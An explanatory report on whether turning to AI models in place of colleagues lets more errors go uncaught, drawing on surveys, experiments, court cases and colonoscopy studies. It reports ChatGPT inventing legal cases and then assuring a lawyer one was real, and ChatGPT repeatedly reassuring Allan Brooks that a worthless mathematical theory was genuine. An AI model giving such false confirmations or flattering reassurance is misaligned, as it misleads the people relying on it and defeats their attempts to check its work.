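These studies measure questions, waiting times, votes and accepted answers, but none counts the errors that people caught. All of these measures can change for other reasons. For example, an asker may never return to accept an answer because they have already solved the problem with a chatbot.

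If people caught fewer errors, that wouldn't necessarily be bad. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the forum gives wrong answers to 200 and its readers catch 120 of those, leaving 80 errors in use. If a chatbot gets 50 wrong and its users catch 25, 25 errors remain. People are better off with the chatbot, even though they catch fewer errors and a smaller share of them. To tell whether the move to AI has left more errors in use, we would need to know how often each source is wrong and how often someone notices.

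The forum's half of this comparison is feasible because the site's records contain most of the data needed. Experts could take random samples of answers from before and after November 2022, look for errors without knowing the dates, and then check whether anyone had flagged each error through a comment, edit, downvote or competing answer within, say, a year. They would have to compare questions of similar difficulty and popularity, because a lower correction rate might otherwise only reflect the loss of basic questions.

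Researchers would also have to look for checks that have moved elsewhere. Programmers review one another's code on GitHub, a website for sharing and developing software, and a reviewer there may catch an error that came from a chatbot. *Coding Alone?*, a study of GitHub users, found a weaker link than before between people's output and their participation in public exchanges such as reviews and comments. That is discouraging, but the study didn't measure errors, and some reviewing may now happen in private.

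Measuring the chatbot's half is much harder. Researchers would need a sample of real programming chats, an expert's verdict on each answer, and a later report from the user on whether the code failed and who noticed. AI companies have the chats, but a chat usually ends when the user copies the code, so even the companies may never learn that the code was wrong.

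## Workplaces where questions go to AI before colleagues

Stack Overflow's records show how far the number of posted questions has fallen, but few workplaces record who asked whom for advice. Researchers therefore mostly rely on what employees remember and are willing to report. Employees can probably tell whether they ask colleagues less often than before, but they can't know how many of their mistakes those colleagues would have caught.

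### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed account is *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), from the company that makes the AI assistant Claude. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool.

In the interviews, questions that once went to colleagues now went to Claude first. One employee asked far more questions than before and took 80–90% of them to Claude. Another relied on the team 80% less but still talked to teammates about the remaining 20%, which the employee called "crucial". The questions that still went to colleagues were mostly complex or strategic, or depended on context Claude didn't have.

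The first employee's colleagues may not have lost as many questions as the percentage suggests. If the employee asked twice as many questions in total and took 10–20% of them to colleagues, the colleagues would hear 20–40% as many as before. The total would have to grow five- to tenfold for them to hear the same number.

About half of the interviewees reported no change in how their teams worked together. Others said they now worked more with Claude than with any colleague. Some were glad not to take up other people's time, while one disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" so often. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but added that the junior staff got better answers and learned faster.

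A team can hold the same meetings as before while its members take their small questions to AI instead of each other, so colleagues may be checking less even if they seem to work together as much as ever. Someone who asks a colleague how to speed up a database query may learn that the team is about to delete the table. Claude can't warn them unless it has access to the plan.

Two other interviews show what such a loss could involve. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a very talented junior engineer might have. It took experience to see the problem, so a junior engineer who got the same proposal and asked nobody might well have used it. Another employee used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer teammates' questions from memory, but now had to ask AI. A teammate who goes to that person for a second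 opinion may get the AI's answer again.

Anthropic's staff checked much of Claude's work themselves. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, and many gave Claude tasks whose results were easy to verify. But when the engineering department adopted Claude Code, the number of code changes merged per engineer per day rose by 67%, so colleagues would have had two-thirds more to review if they reviewed every change as before. Anthropic doesn't report whether reviewers missed more faults.

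Anthropic sells Claude, and its employees didn't answer anonymously, so they may have praised it too much. About half of the responses came through a post in an internal chat channel, and the interviewees were the first 53 to respond, which probably favoured people with strong opinions. Few other workplaces had adopted AI so thoroughly by then. The best models available to the staff were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and later models can answer more of the questions that still went to colleagues in 2025.

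### Surveys of other workplaces

BetterUp Labs and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in the United States. According to SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), 49% said their teammates ask AI first and so come to them less often. Only 20% said they themselves habitually go to AI rather than colleagues.

Both figures could be accurate, since when one person stops asking five colleagues questions, all five may notice. But the 49% are guessing at other people's reasons. A teammate who asks fewer questions may have turned to AI or learned the job.

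BetterUp sells professional training and coaching (Fortune, 2025), so it benefits if employers worry about how AI affects relationships at work. BetterUp's *The case for conditions* (2026) argues that AI improves performance only in organisations with a strong coaching culture, and ends by inviting readers to request a demo. It also draws on a separate survey of 696 managers, in which team coordination was 33% lower where managers used AI instead of conversations such as mentoring and feedback. AI may not have caused this, because managers of badly coordinated teams may already have been more likely to avoid such conversations.

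A much larger survey from MyIQ, which sells intelligence tests and cognitive training, covered more than 22,000 employees in ten regions. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports that 74% of regular AI users now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague, and that 59% ask colleagues for second opinions less often than before they used AI.

The 59% figure is the most direct evidence on whether people seek fewer second opinions, but it doesn't measure how much less often each person asks. Someone who went from asking ten times a month to nine counts the same as someone who stopped asking. MyIQ cautions that its findings don't establish that AI directly weakens workplace relationships.

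Employees who ask their colleagues less may also no longer know who could check an AI's answer when they doubt it. In the MyIQ survey, 46% said they now know less about how their colleagues think and approach problems.

Other surveys give different figures because their questions differ. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that half of employees use AI instead of collaborating with peers or supervisors. Print in the Channel reports a survey in which 32% of workers have spoken to colleagues less since they started using generative AI. Many employees probably seek fewer second opinions from one another, but the size of the change is uncertain, and none of these surveys measured errors.

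### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People may ask colleagues less often partly because AI makes them feel they already know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested part of this explanation in five online experiments with 3,132 people.

Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers randomly let some participants also see an AI's answer. They used Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time, so that correct advice couldn't explain any effect.

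In Study 1a, participants could query the model live. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later studies used answers saved from Study 1a. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, while the others had no money at stake. Study 3 reminded participants of these terms at every question. Participants had to request the AI's answer in every study except Study 4, where it appeared automatically.

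| Study | Participants | Paid for accuracy | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 in all | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 in all | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
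| 4 | 853 in all | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI lowered the share of "don't know" responses by 16 to 41 percentage points. The smallest drop was in Study 2, which also asked participants how confident they were and may have encouraged them to guess. Without payment, average confidence in that study was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it.

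The AI group gave many more wrong answers. In Study 3, without payment, people got about 40% of the questions wrong on their own and 87% wrong with AI. The AI group also got fewer right, so some must have accepted the AI's wrong answers to questions they would have got right alone. The medical trials showed the same automation bias.

Payment helped a little. In Study 3, it reduced the average number of requests for AI advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and people with AI answered more questions correctly and admitted ignorance more often. But paid participants with AI still admitted ignorance on only 8% of questions, compared with 41% for paid participants without it. At these rates, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and someone without it about 3 cents.

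Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would increase "don't know" responses less when AI was available, but they found no significant difference of this kind in any of the three studies. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to withhold an answer, not their ability to. The stakes were tiny, though, and people who could lose a job or harm a patient might be more careful.

### From "I don't know" to asking a colleague

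The link between these experiments and the workplace is an inference. People ask someone else when they don't know something, so an employee who feels sure of the AI's answer has little reason to consult a colleague. Suppose people asked a colleague whenever they would otherwise say "I don't know". At the unpaid rates in Study 3, they would ask about 32 of every 100 questions without AI and only 2 with it. The number of wrong answers they accepted without asking a colleague would rise from 40 to 87.

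The experiments didn't test this step, because participants had no colleague to ask. Some may have copied the AI's answer because it was easier than thinking about a film they had never seen. At work, they might still ask a colleague before acting on it. But the high confidence ratings suggest that many believed what they had copied.

The results could also look very different with a better AI. When given the same questions, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest one but often got the others right. Nobody has tested whether "don't know" responses fall as sharply when the advice is usually correct. If they did, most people would be better off, because they would have a right answer instead of none. The harm would come from the remaining errors, which people would have no particular reason to doubt.

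In the MyIQ survey, 62% of regular users similarly said that AI had made them more confident in deciding independently. Some may have good reason to be, because they now have better information. Others may be confident but mistaken, like the participants who were sure of a wrong answer about a turtle.

### Help without waiting or embarrassment

Asking an AI removes a human check only if the person would otherwise have asked someone, and often they wouldn't have. In *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers*, Mousicos (2026) reports an Adobe survey in which workers were seventeen times more likely to ask an AI agent an obvious question than to ask their own manager. A new employee who would otherwise have guessed to avoid looking foolish loses no second opinion by asking AI, and will probably make fewer mistakes.

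Convenience matters even more. Newser describes a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries. Their most common reason for using AI instead of a colleague was that it is available at any hour (42%), followed by its speed and quality (30%), while 17% liked that it doesn't judge them. Microsoft and Adobe both sell AI assistants, so their commercial interest is the opposite of BetterUp's.

Colleagues may have little time to help. In *AI can weaken relationships between people*, Downes (2026) recalls a manager suggesting that a colleague help him with some coding and a server. The response was "Just use Claude." Downes suggests, only partly as a joke, that colleagues should try being better colleagues. He adds that working on a team often means putting your own projects aside for someone else's.

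A colleague who helps may still be wrong. Most of the models in Zöller and colleagues' study were more accurate than the average physician. An employee who replaces a mediocre adviser with a good AI may make fewer errors overall, even if some of the new errors are harder to notice.

Business Report's *Workers are increasingly turning to AI as their go-to teacher* describes a survey of more than 1,000 US workers. In it, 63% had used AI to learn skills they had never been formally taught, often because it was faster and more discreet than asking colleagues. But 65% worried about the accuracy of AI-generated information. If that worry leads them to check important answers with someone, the pattern in the film experiments may be weaker at work.

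People can also use AI together with colleagues. Fortune (2025) reports that in an experiment at Procter & Gamble, AI could supply much of the expertise that someone working alone would otherwise get from a teammate. Teams that used AI still produced better results than teams without it or individuals with it.

### Whether more errors get through

BetterUp's research on "workslop" comes closest to measuring errors. Workslop is AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance, so other people have to fix it. Fortune describes a survey in which 40% of workers had come across it in the previous month, and 53% of desk workers in BetterUp's own report admit to sending it.

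The 40% figure covers only poor work that somebody recognised. If colleagues stopped looking closely at one another's documents, fewer people would report workslop and more of it would stay in use. A falling figure could therefore mean that the work had improved or that people had stopped checking it.

Companies could learn more by investigating serious faults. For each one, they would need to find out whether the error came from an AI, which colleagues saw the work before it was used, and who noticed the problem. They would still miss errors that nobody has found.

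## Who noticed the error in three public incidents

When an AI error becomes a public scandal, court papers and news reports often record who noticed it and how. In two of the three incidents in this section, someone outside the organisation that made the mistake caught it. In the third, a man got little help from other people, and a second chatbot corrected the first.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline set by an international treaty. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year period, and he needed earlier court decisions to support this.

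In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) found that Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases through its research service. Schwartz therefore turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before. He asked it to argue his point, then to provide cases, then to "show me more cases", and ChatGPT invented the cases it gave him.

Schwartz wasn't licensed to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted his research. He read the document for style and grammar, but didn't look up any of the cases it cited.

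Avianca's lawyers noticed the error. On 15 March they told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and that the few they found didn't support Mata's argument. They listed seven missing decisions by name. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but assumed ChatGPT had found the cases somewhere hard to reach.

The court then searched for the cases, couldn't find them either, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. He filed excerpts that Schwartz had put together, including six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into the story of another man who couldn't board an overbooked flight. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided it confirmed that the decision wasn't genuine.

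Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first affidavit suggested that this answer had misled him before he filed the documents. He later swore that he had asked only in May, after the judge threatened sanctions, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. The judge treated his changing story as evidence of bad faith.

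Whenever Schwartz asked ChatGPT, he was relying on the source he was trying to check, whereas a search of a legal database could serve as an independent check. He knew of free websites where he could enter a citation, and he admitted that he had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. That failure was already good evidence of the error, but he explained it away because he didn't believe ChatGPT could invent a case.

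In June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to the judges whose names ChatGPT had used. He added that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the error soon after Avianca's reply. Avianca's lawyers had found the problem within two weeks, but Mata's lawyers took another ten weeks to acknowledge it.

### Why opponents check

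A lawyer has to answer the other side's argument, which normally means reading the decisions it cites. A database search is enough to show that a case doesn't exist, and the lawyer also has the legal training needed to tell whether a real case supports the argument.

The opponent also has something to gain. Exposing an invented precedent removes part of the other side's argument and makes the judge doubt the rest. It may even win the opponent money. The New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law AI* describes an English housing case, *Ayinde*, in which a barrister cited five cases that didn't exist. The housing authority's solicitor raised the problem and threatened to seek an order making the other side's lawyers pay the wasted costs. A colleague who spots the same mistake gains much less by mentioning it and may annoy a friend.

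An opponent can also persist when the person who made the error objects, whereas a junior colleague might well back down. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes another case, *Campos*, in which a lawyer accused her opponent of incompetence for failing to find citations that the lawyer's AI had invented.

But opponents miss errors too. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases while preparing for the hearing, and asked the other side's lawyer why nobody had raised them. An opponent who expects to win anyway may see no point in looking up every citation.

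Sometimes the judge misses the error too. *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* reports that a trial court rejected a wife's petition in an order that relied partly on two fictitious cases. The error was discovered only because she appealed. Reason's *AI in Court* reports that a California appeals court upheld an order that cited nonexistent cases. The opposing lawyer had introduced the cases, and the appellant's lawyer had failed to spot the error.

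### More than 2,300 court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, began collecting such incidents in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases as of November 2026. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't try to cover every fake citation.

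Both opponents and judges find these errors, but it isn't clear in what proportion. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, opposing lawyers often point them out and judges sometimes discover them. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 of the database's American cases, all involving errors filed by lawyers, but did not separate errors found by opponents from those found by courts.

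Pfefferkorn did find out who had made the errors. Of the 129 law firms and public offices involved, 65 were lawyers practising alone and another 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The number of solo lawyers fits the argument that colleagues catch mistakes, since a lawyer who works alone has no colleague to read a draft. But most American lawyers' offices are small, and small firms are less likely to pay for good databases, so the figures don't show that a colleague would have helped. Mata's lawyers worked together, but that didn't prevent their error.

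Many of the people in these cases have no lawyer. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally puts the share at 64% of 100 British entries, though some entries are only suspected AI errors. *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, 2025) puts it at 78% of 87 Australian cases. AI probably didn't replace a legal colleague for most of these people, because they had none. The other side's lawyer or the judge may be the first trained person to read their argument.

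Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point out that when the people who file documents don't check them, opponents, law clerks and judges have to. They also tested whether AI could do some of this checking, using 1,300 short legal texts, many with planted errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could search legal databases. But its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. It was weakest at spotting wrong page numbers, partly because it couldn't access the pages.

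Such a tool compares the citation with a record that the first AI didn't write, which Schwartz's question to ChatGPT did not do. A person still has to review the warnings, but that is less work than looking up every case.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte about the computer system that automatically penalises people on welfare, for example by pausing their payments. The department had paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for the report, according to Newsday (2025).

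Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. Accounting Times reports that he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. Most readers would have had to look up each reference to discover this, and few people do that with a government report. Rudge worked in the same field as the supposed authors, so he could much more easily recognise that they hadn't written these things.

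He alerted journalists, and the Australian Financial Review published the story in August. *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a later article from the same newspaper, says that the errors included three academic references that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Any review of the report at Deloitte and the department had failed to remove these errors. Anyone at either organisation could have compared the quotation with the judgment.

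Deloitte investigated, and in October the department quietly replaced the report on its website. The new version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewrote the reference list. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee. TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI* adds that the new version disclosed the use of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and stated that the corrections didn't affect the findings or recommendations. Rudge disagreed, arguing that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed method that Deloitte hadn't disclosed at first.

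Rudge's discovery doesn't settle that dispute. Invented references show that nobody checked the sources properly, but the conclusions could still be right, or wrong in ways much harder to see than a book that doesn't exist. A report with genuine references and a mistaken reading of welfare law might have drawn no attention.

A similar error appeared in a Deloitte report for a government in Canada. Fortune (2025) reports that it cited a paper supposedly co-written by Tomblin Murphy, a nursing academic at Dalhousie University. She said the paper didn't exist and she had worked with only three of the six other named co-authors. People can easily recognise a false citation that names them, if they see it.

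Nobody had hired Rudge to review the Australian report, and he could discover that it misquoted his colleagues only because the department had published it. His check was unrequested, like those Stack Overflow's readers used to provide, and it depended on the right person happening to read the report.

### Allan Brooks and the second chatbot

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada, had nobody like Rudge reading his work. In May 2025, his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video of a song about the digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a republished New York Times article, says he had used chatbots for a couple of years. He used Google's Gemini through his employer and the free version of ChatGPT for private questions.

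*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts how, over the next three weeks, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. The conversation lasted about 300 hours and filled some 3,000 pages, according to Futurism. Brooks had doubts but, like Schwartz, he asked ChatGPT to check its own claims. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him.

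Brooks also wrote to outside experts about the supposed discovery, but hardly any answered. A mathematician might have quickly seen that the theory was worthless, but experts have little reason to spend an afternoon on a stranger's revolutionary theory. Brooks couldn't judge the theory from the lack of replies either, since experts ignore both good and bad ideas from strangers.

Brooks eventually described his discovery to Gemini and got the reply that it was almost certainly not real. According to a New York Times article excerpted in Longreads (2025), Gemini could recognize this because it received the whole fantastic story in his first message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up with him piece by piece. Brooks stopped believing in the discovery and later sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had caused his delusion and destroyed his reputation.

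This case counts against the claim that a second AI is a poor substitute for a person. Gemini was immediately available and answered correctly, which made it a better check than the experts who could have done the same but mostly stayed silent.

Brooks's case is weaker evidence about errors that models share. Different models often give the same wrong answer to a factual question, but Brooks's theory had grown out of one long conversation that Gemini hadn't taken part in. If the explanation in the New York Times is right, starting a new conversation mattered more than switching to another company's model. A new conversation with ChatGPT might also have exposed the error, and Gemini might have endorsed the theory if Brooks had given it all 3,000 pages of the original conversation.

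### What the successful checkers had in common

The people and systems that failed to catch the errors are as informative as those that succeeded.

| Possible checker | Expertise | Reason to check | Access to the work | Independence from the AI | Caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoDuca, Schwartz's colleague | Lawyer, new to the subject | Professional duty, but trusted Schwartz | Full | Yes, had he looked up the cases | No |
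| ChatGPT, asked again | Broad but unreliable | Answers any question | Full | None | No |
| Avianca's lawyers | Trained in law | Wanted to win | Had to receive the filing | Yes, searched for the cases | Yes |
| Rudge | Knew the field and its authors | Professional interest | Only because the report was public | Yes | Yes |
| Experts Brooks wrote to | Probably enough | Very little | Only what he sent | Yes | Hardly any replied |
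| Gemini | Broad | Answers any question | Brooks's description | Another company's model and a fresh start | Yes |

A checker who lacks even one of these may catch nothing. LoDuca could have found the error with a few searches, since he didn't need to know aviation law to see that a case was missing. He was the only person in the table who could have stopped the error before it reached the court. Brooks's experts probably had the knowledge but no reason to use it.

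Both people who caught an error in these incidents were outsiders, whereas the argument about expertise networks is usually about losing colleagues. They could still have caught the errors if everyone at the law firm and at Deloitte had asked AI instead of each other. But this protection is more fragile than it seems, because outsiders can rely on AI too. If Avianca's lawyers had asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases instead of looking for them, they might have received a convincing summary of *Varghese*.

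Outsiders also catch errors late. The government had already paid for the report and published it when Rudge read it. A colleague who asks "where did you find this case?" before anyone files the document can prevent the incident.

### The errors missing from the record

Such a question would not appear in Charlotin's database, however, so public incidents make colleagues look less useful than they are. We know of one quiet correction only because the judge in Mata's case mentioned it in a footnote to the order. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief, then noticed the mistake and corrected it.

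The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession lists several other reasons why AI errors don't appear in its collection of 520 cases. Court staff or opponents may raise a problem that the parties settle before the hearing. A judge may leave the error out of the final decision, or the court may never publish that decision. Sometimes nobody notices the error. The number of recorded cases also depends on how easy they are to find. The United States accounts for 319 of the 520, partly because its federal courts put so many documents online.

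Brooks's story has the same problem. People whose friends talk them out of a delusion on the first evening don't make the news, and neither do people who ask a second chatbot, get the same encouragement and go on believing. The incident shows that a second AI can end a false belief, but not how often it does.

A collection like Charlotin's includes only errors that someone caught and that reached a published decision. A collection of 400 could come from 500 errors if 80% were caught and published, or from 4,000 if 10% were.

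This also makes trends hard to interpret. According to Robert, Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, which is plausible, but the count would have fallen about as much if lawyers had made just as many errors and the share caught had dropped from 50% to 41%.

Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of ChatGPT to draft the same 92 legal documents. About 25% of the citations from early versions were fake. That figure fell to 1.2% with the best version of mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Later models may well do better. But the test counted only cases that didn't exist or didn't match their citations, which are the errors an opponent can find most easily. If AI now makes fewer of these errors but subtly misreads real cases more often, a falling count could hide errors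 that people are less likely to catch.

The most direct way to find out how many errors go unnoticed is to check every citation in a random sample of court filings, whether or not anyone complained. Another method, which biologists use to count animals, needs two groups who search separately. Suppose that opponents find 60 errors in a set of filings, judges find 50, and 30 are on both lists. The judges found half of the opponents' errors, so if the two groups miss errors independently, the judges probably found about half of all errors. The total would then be about 100, and both groups would have missed about 20 of them.

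If some errors are hard for everyone to find, the real total will be higher than the estimate. Shared difficulty also led programmers working separately to make the same mistakes. The estimate also depends on separate searches, which are rare in court. The judge in Mata's case looked for the decisions after Avianca's lawyers had told him which ones were missing.

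## Colonoscopy and the upkeep of unaided skill

Avianca's lawyers and Christopher Rudge caught invented sources because they could judge the work without relying on an AI. Colleagues can check one another's work this way only while they keep the skill. People who use AI for a task every day may lose it through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. Deskilling shows when people have to work without the AI, unlike the automation bias of physicians who followed ChatGPT's wrong advice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

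The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer, so many clinics track the figure. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

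### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change to allow for the doctors getting used to the system.

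The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for an average of 27.6 years. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

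The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers after the change compared with six before it. If they were missing more growths, these were probably mostly the less dangerous kind, though advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate change.

### Practice, attention, patients and chance

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation for the fall. The doctors did 795 unaided examinations before the change and 648 after it, not counting those the researchers excluded, so they had lost less than a fifth of their unaided practice on such patients, over only three months. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill so fast and suggested that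 their habits may have changed instead.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less over the image when AI was helping. The Polish doctors could see whether the AI was on, so if they had started to search less carefully, they did so even when they knew it would not mark growths for them.

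Osmani also pointed to workload, since the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. But Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have been doing different examinations rather than many more.

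The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex but didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. The results with AI also suggest that something else had changed. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. In an earlier trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less attentive on all days, including those with AI.

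Some of the fall may be due to chance. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women account for about two-thirds of the total drop. A group with an unusually high rate in one period will tend to be closer to average in the next, whether or not anyone introduces AI. Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility for the two centres that started with the highest rates and then fell furthest.

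The researchers describe the study, in their reply to letters about it, as designed to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions. The study is good evidence that unaided detection fell in these centres, but much weaker evidence that the doctors had lost a skill.

### Later studies in Japan, Norway and the United States

Nobody has clearly replicated the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this study, and two later colonoscopy studies didn't find deskilling.

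*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 examinations of matched patients, detection without AI didn't decline, and the doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), described this as reassuring but noted that the team included developers of the AI system. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

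Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the same data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and only 16 in the equally large group with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In the *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answers that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so the groups probably differed in ways the researchers hadn't measured. That is plausible, but it also means the groups were less well matched than they looked.

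*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to a rebuttal. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

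| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Leaving out polyps under 5 millimetres may also have hidden a loss, because AI mostly helps doctors find small ones.

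Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in their study had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect in Poland may therefore disappear once doctors work without AI for a while. This would be good news for a hospital that stops using AI on purpose, but a hospital whose AI fails suddenly would be in the Polish doctors' position, with staff who were using it the day before.

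Trainees are a separate concern because they may never acquire unaided skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study had only six endoscopists. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial's concern that AI could instead hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it.

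That editorial accompanied *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), the largest study of AI in colonoscopy. The study compared 42 US veterans' facilities that received AI devices with 97 that had to wait. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The study didn't establish whether doctors lost any skill or whether fewer patients would get cancer. But it suggests that doctors with working AI find more adenomas even if their unaided skill declines somewhat.

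### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

An organisation in that position has a reason to let unaided skill decline, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). The economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research model how much verification capacity an organisation would choose to keep. Verification capacity is people's ability to detect a given kind of error without the automated checker they normally use.

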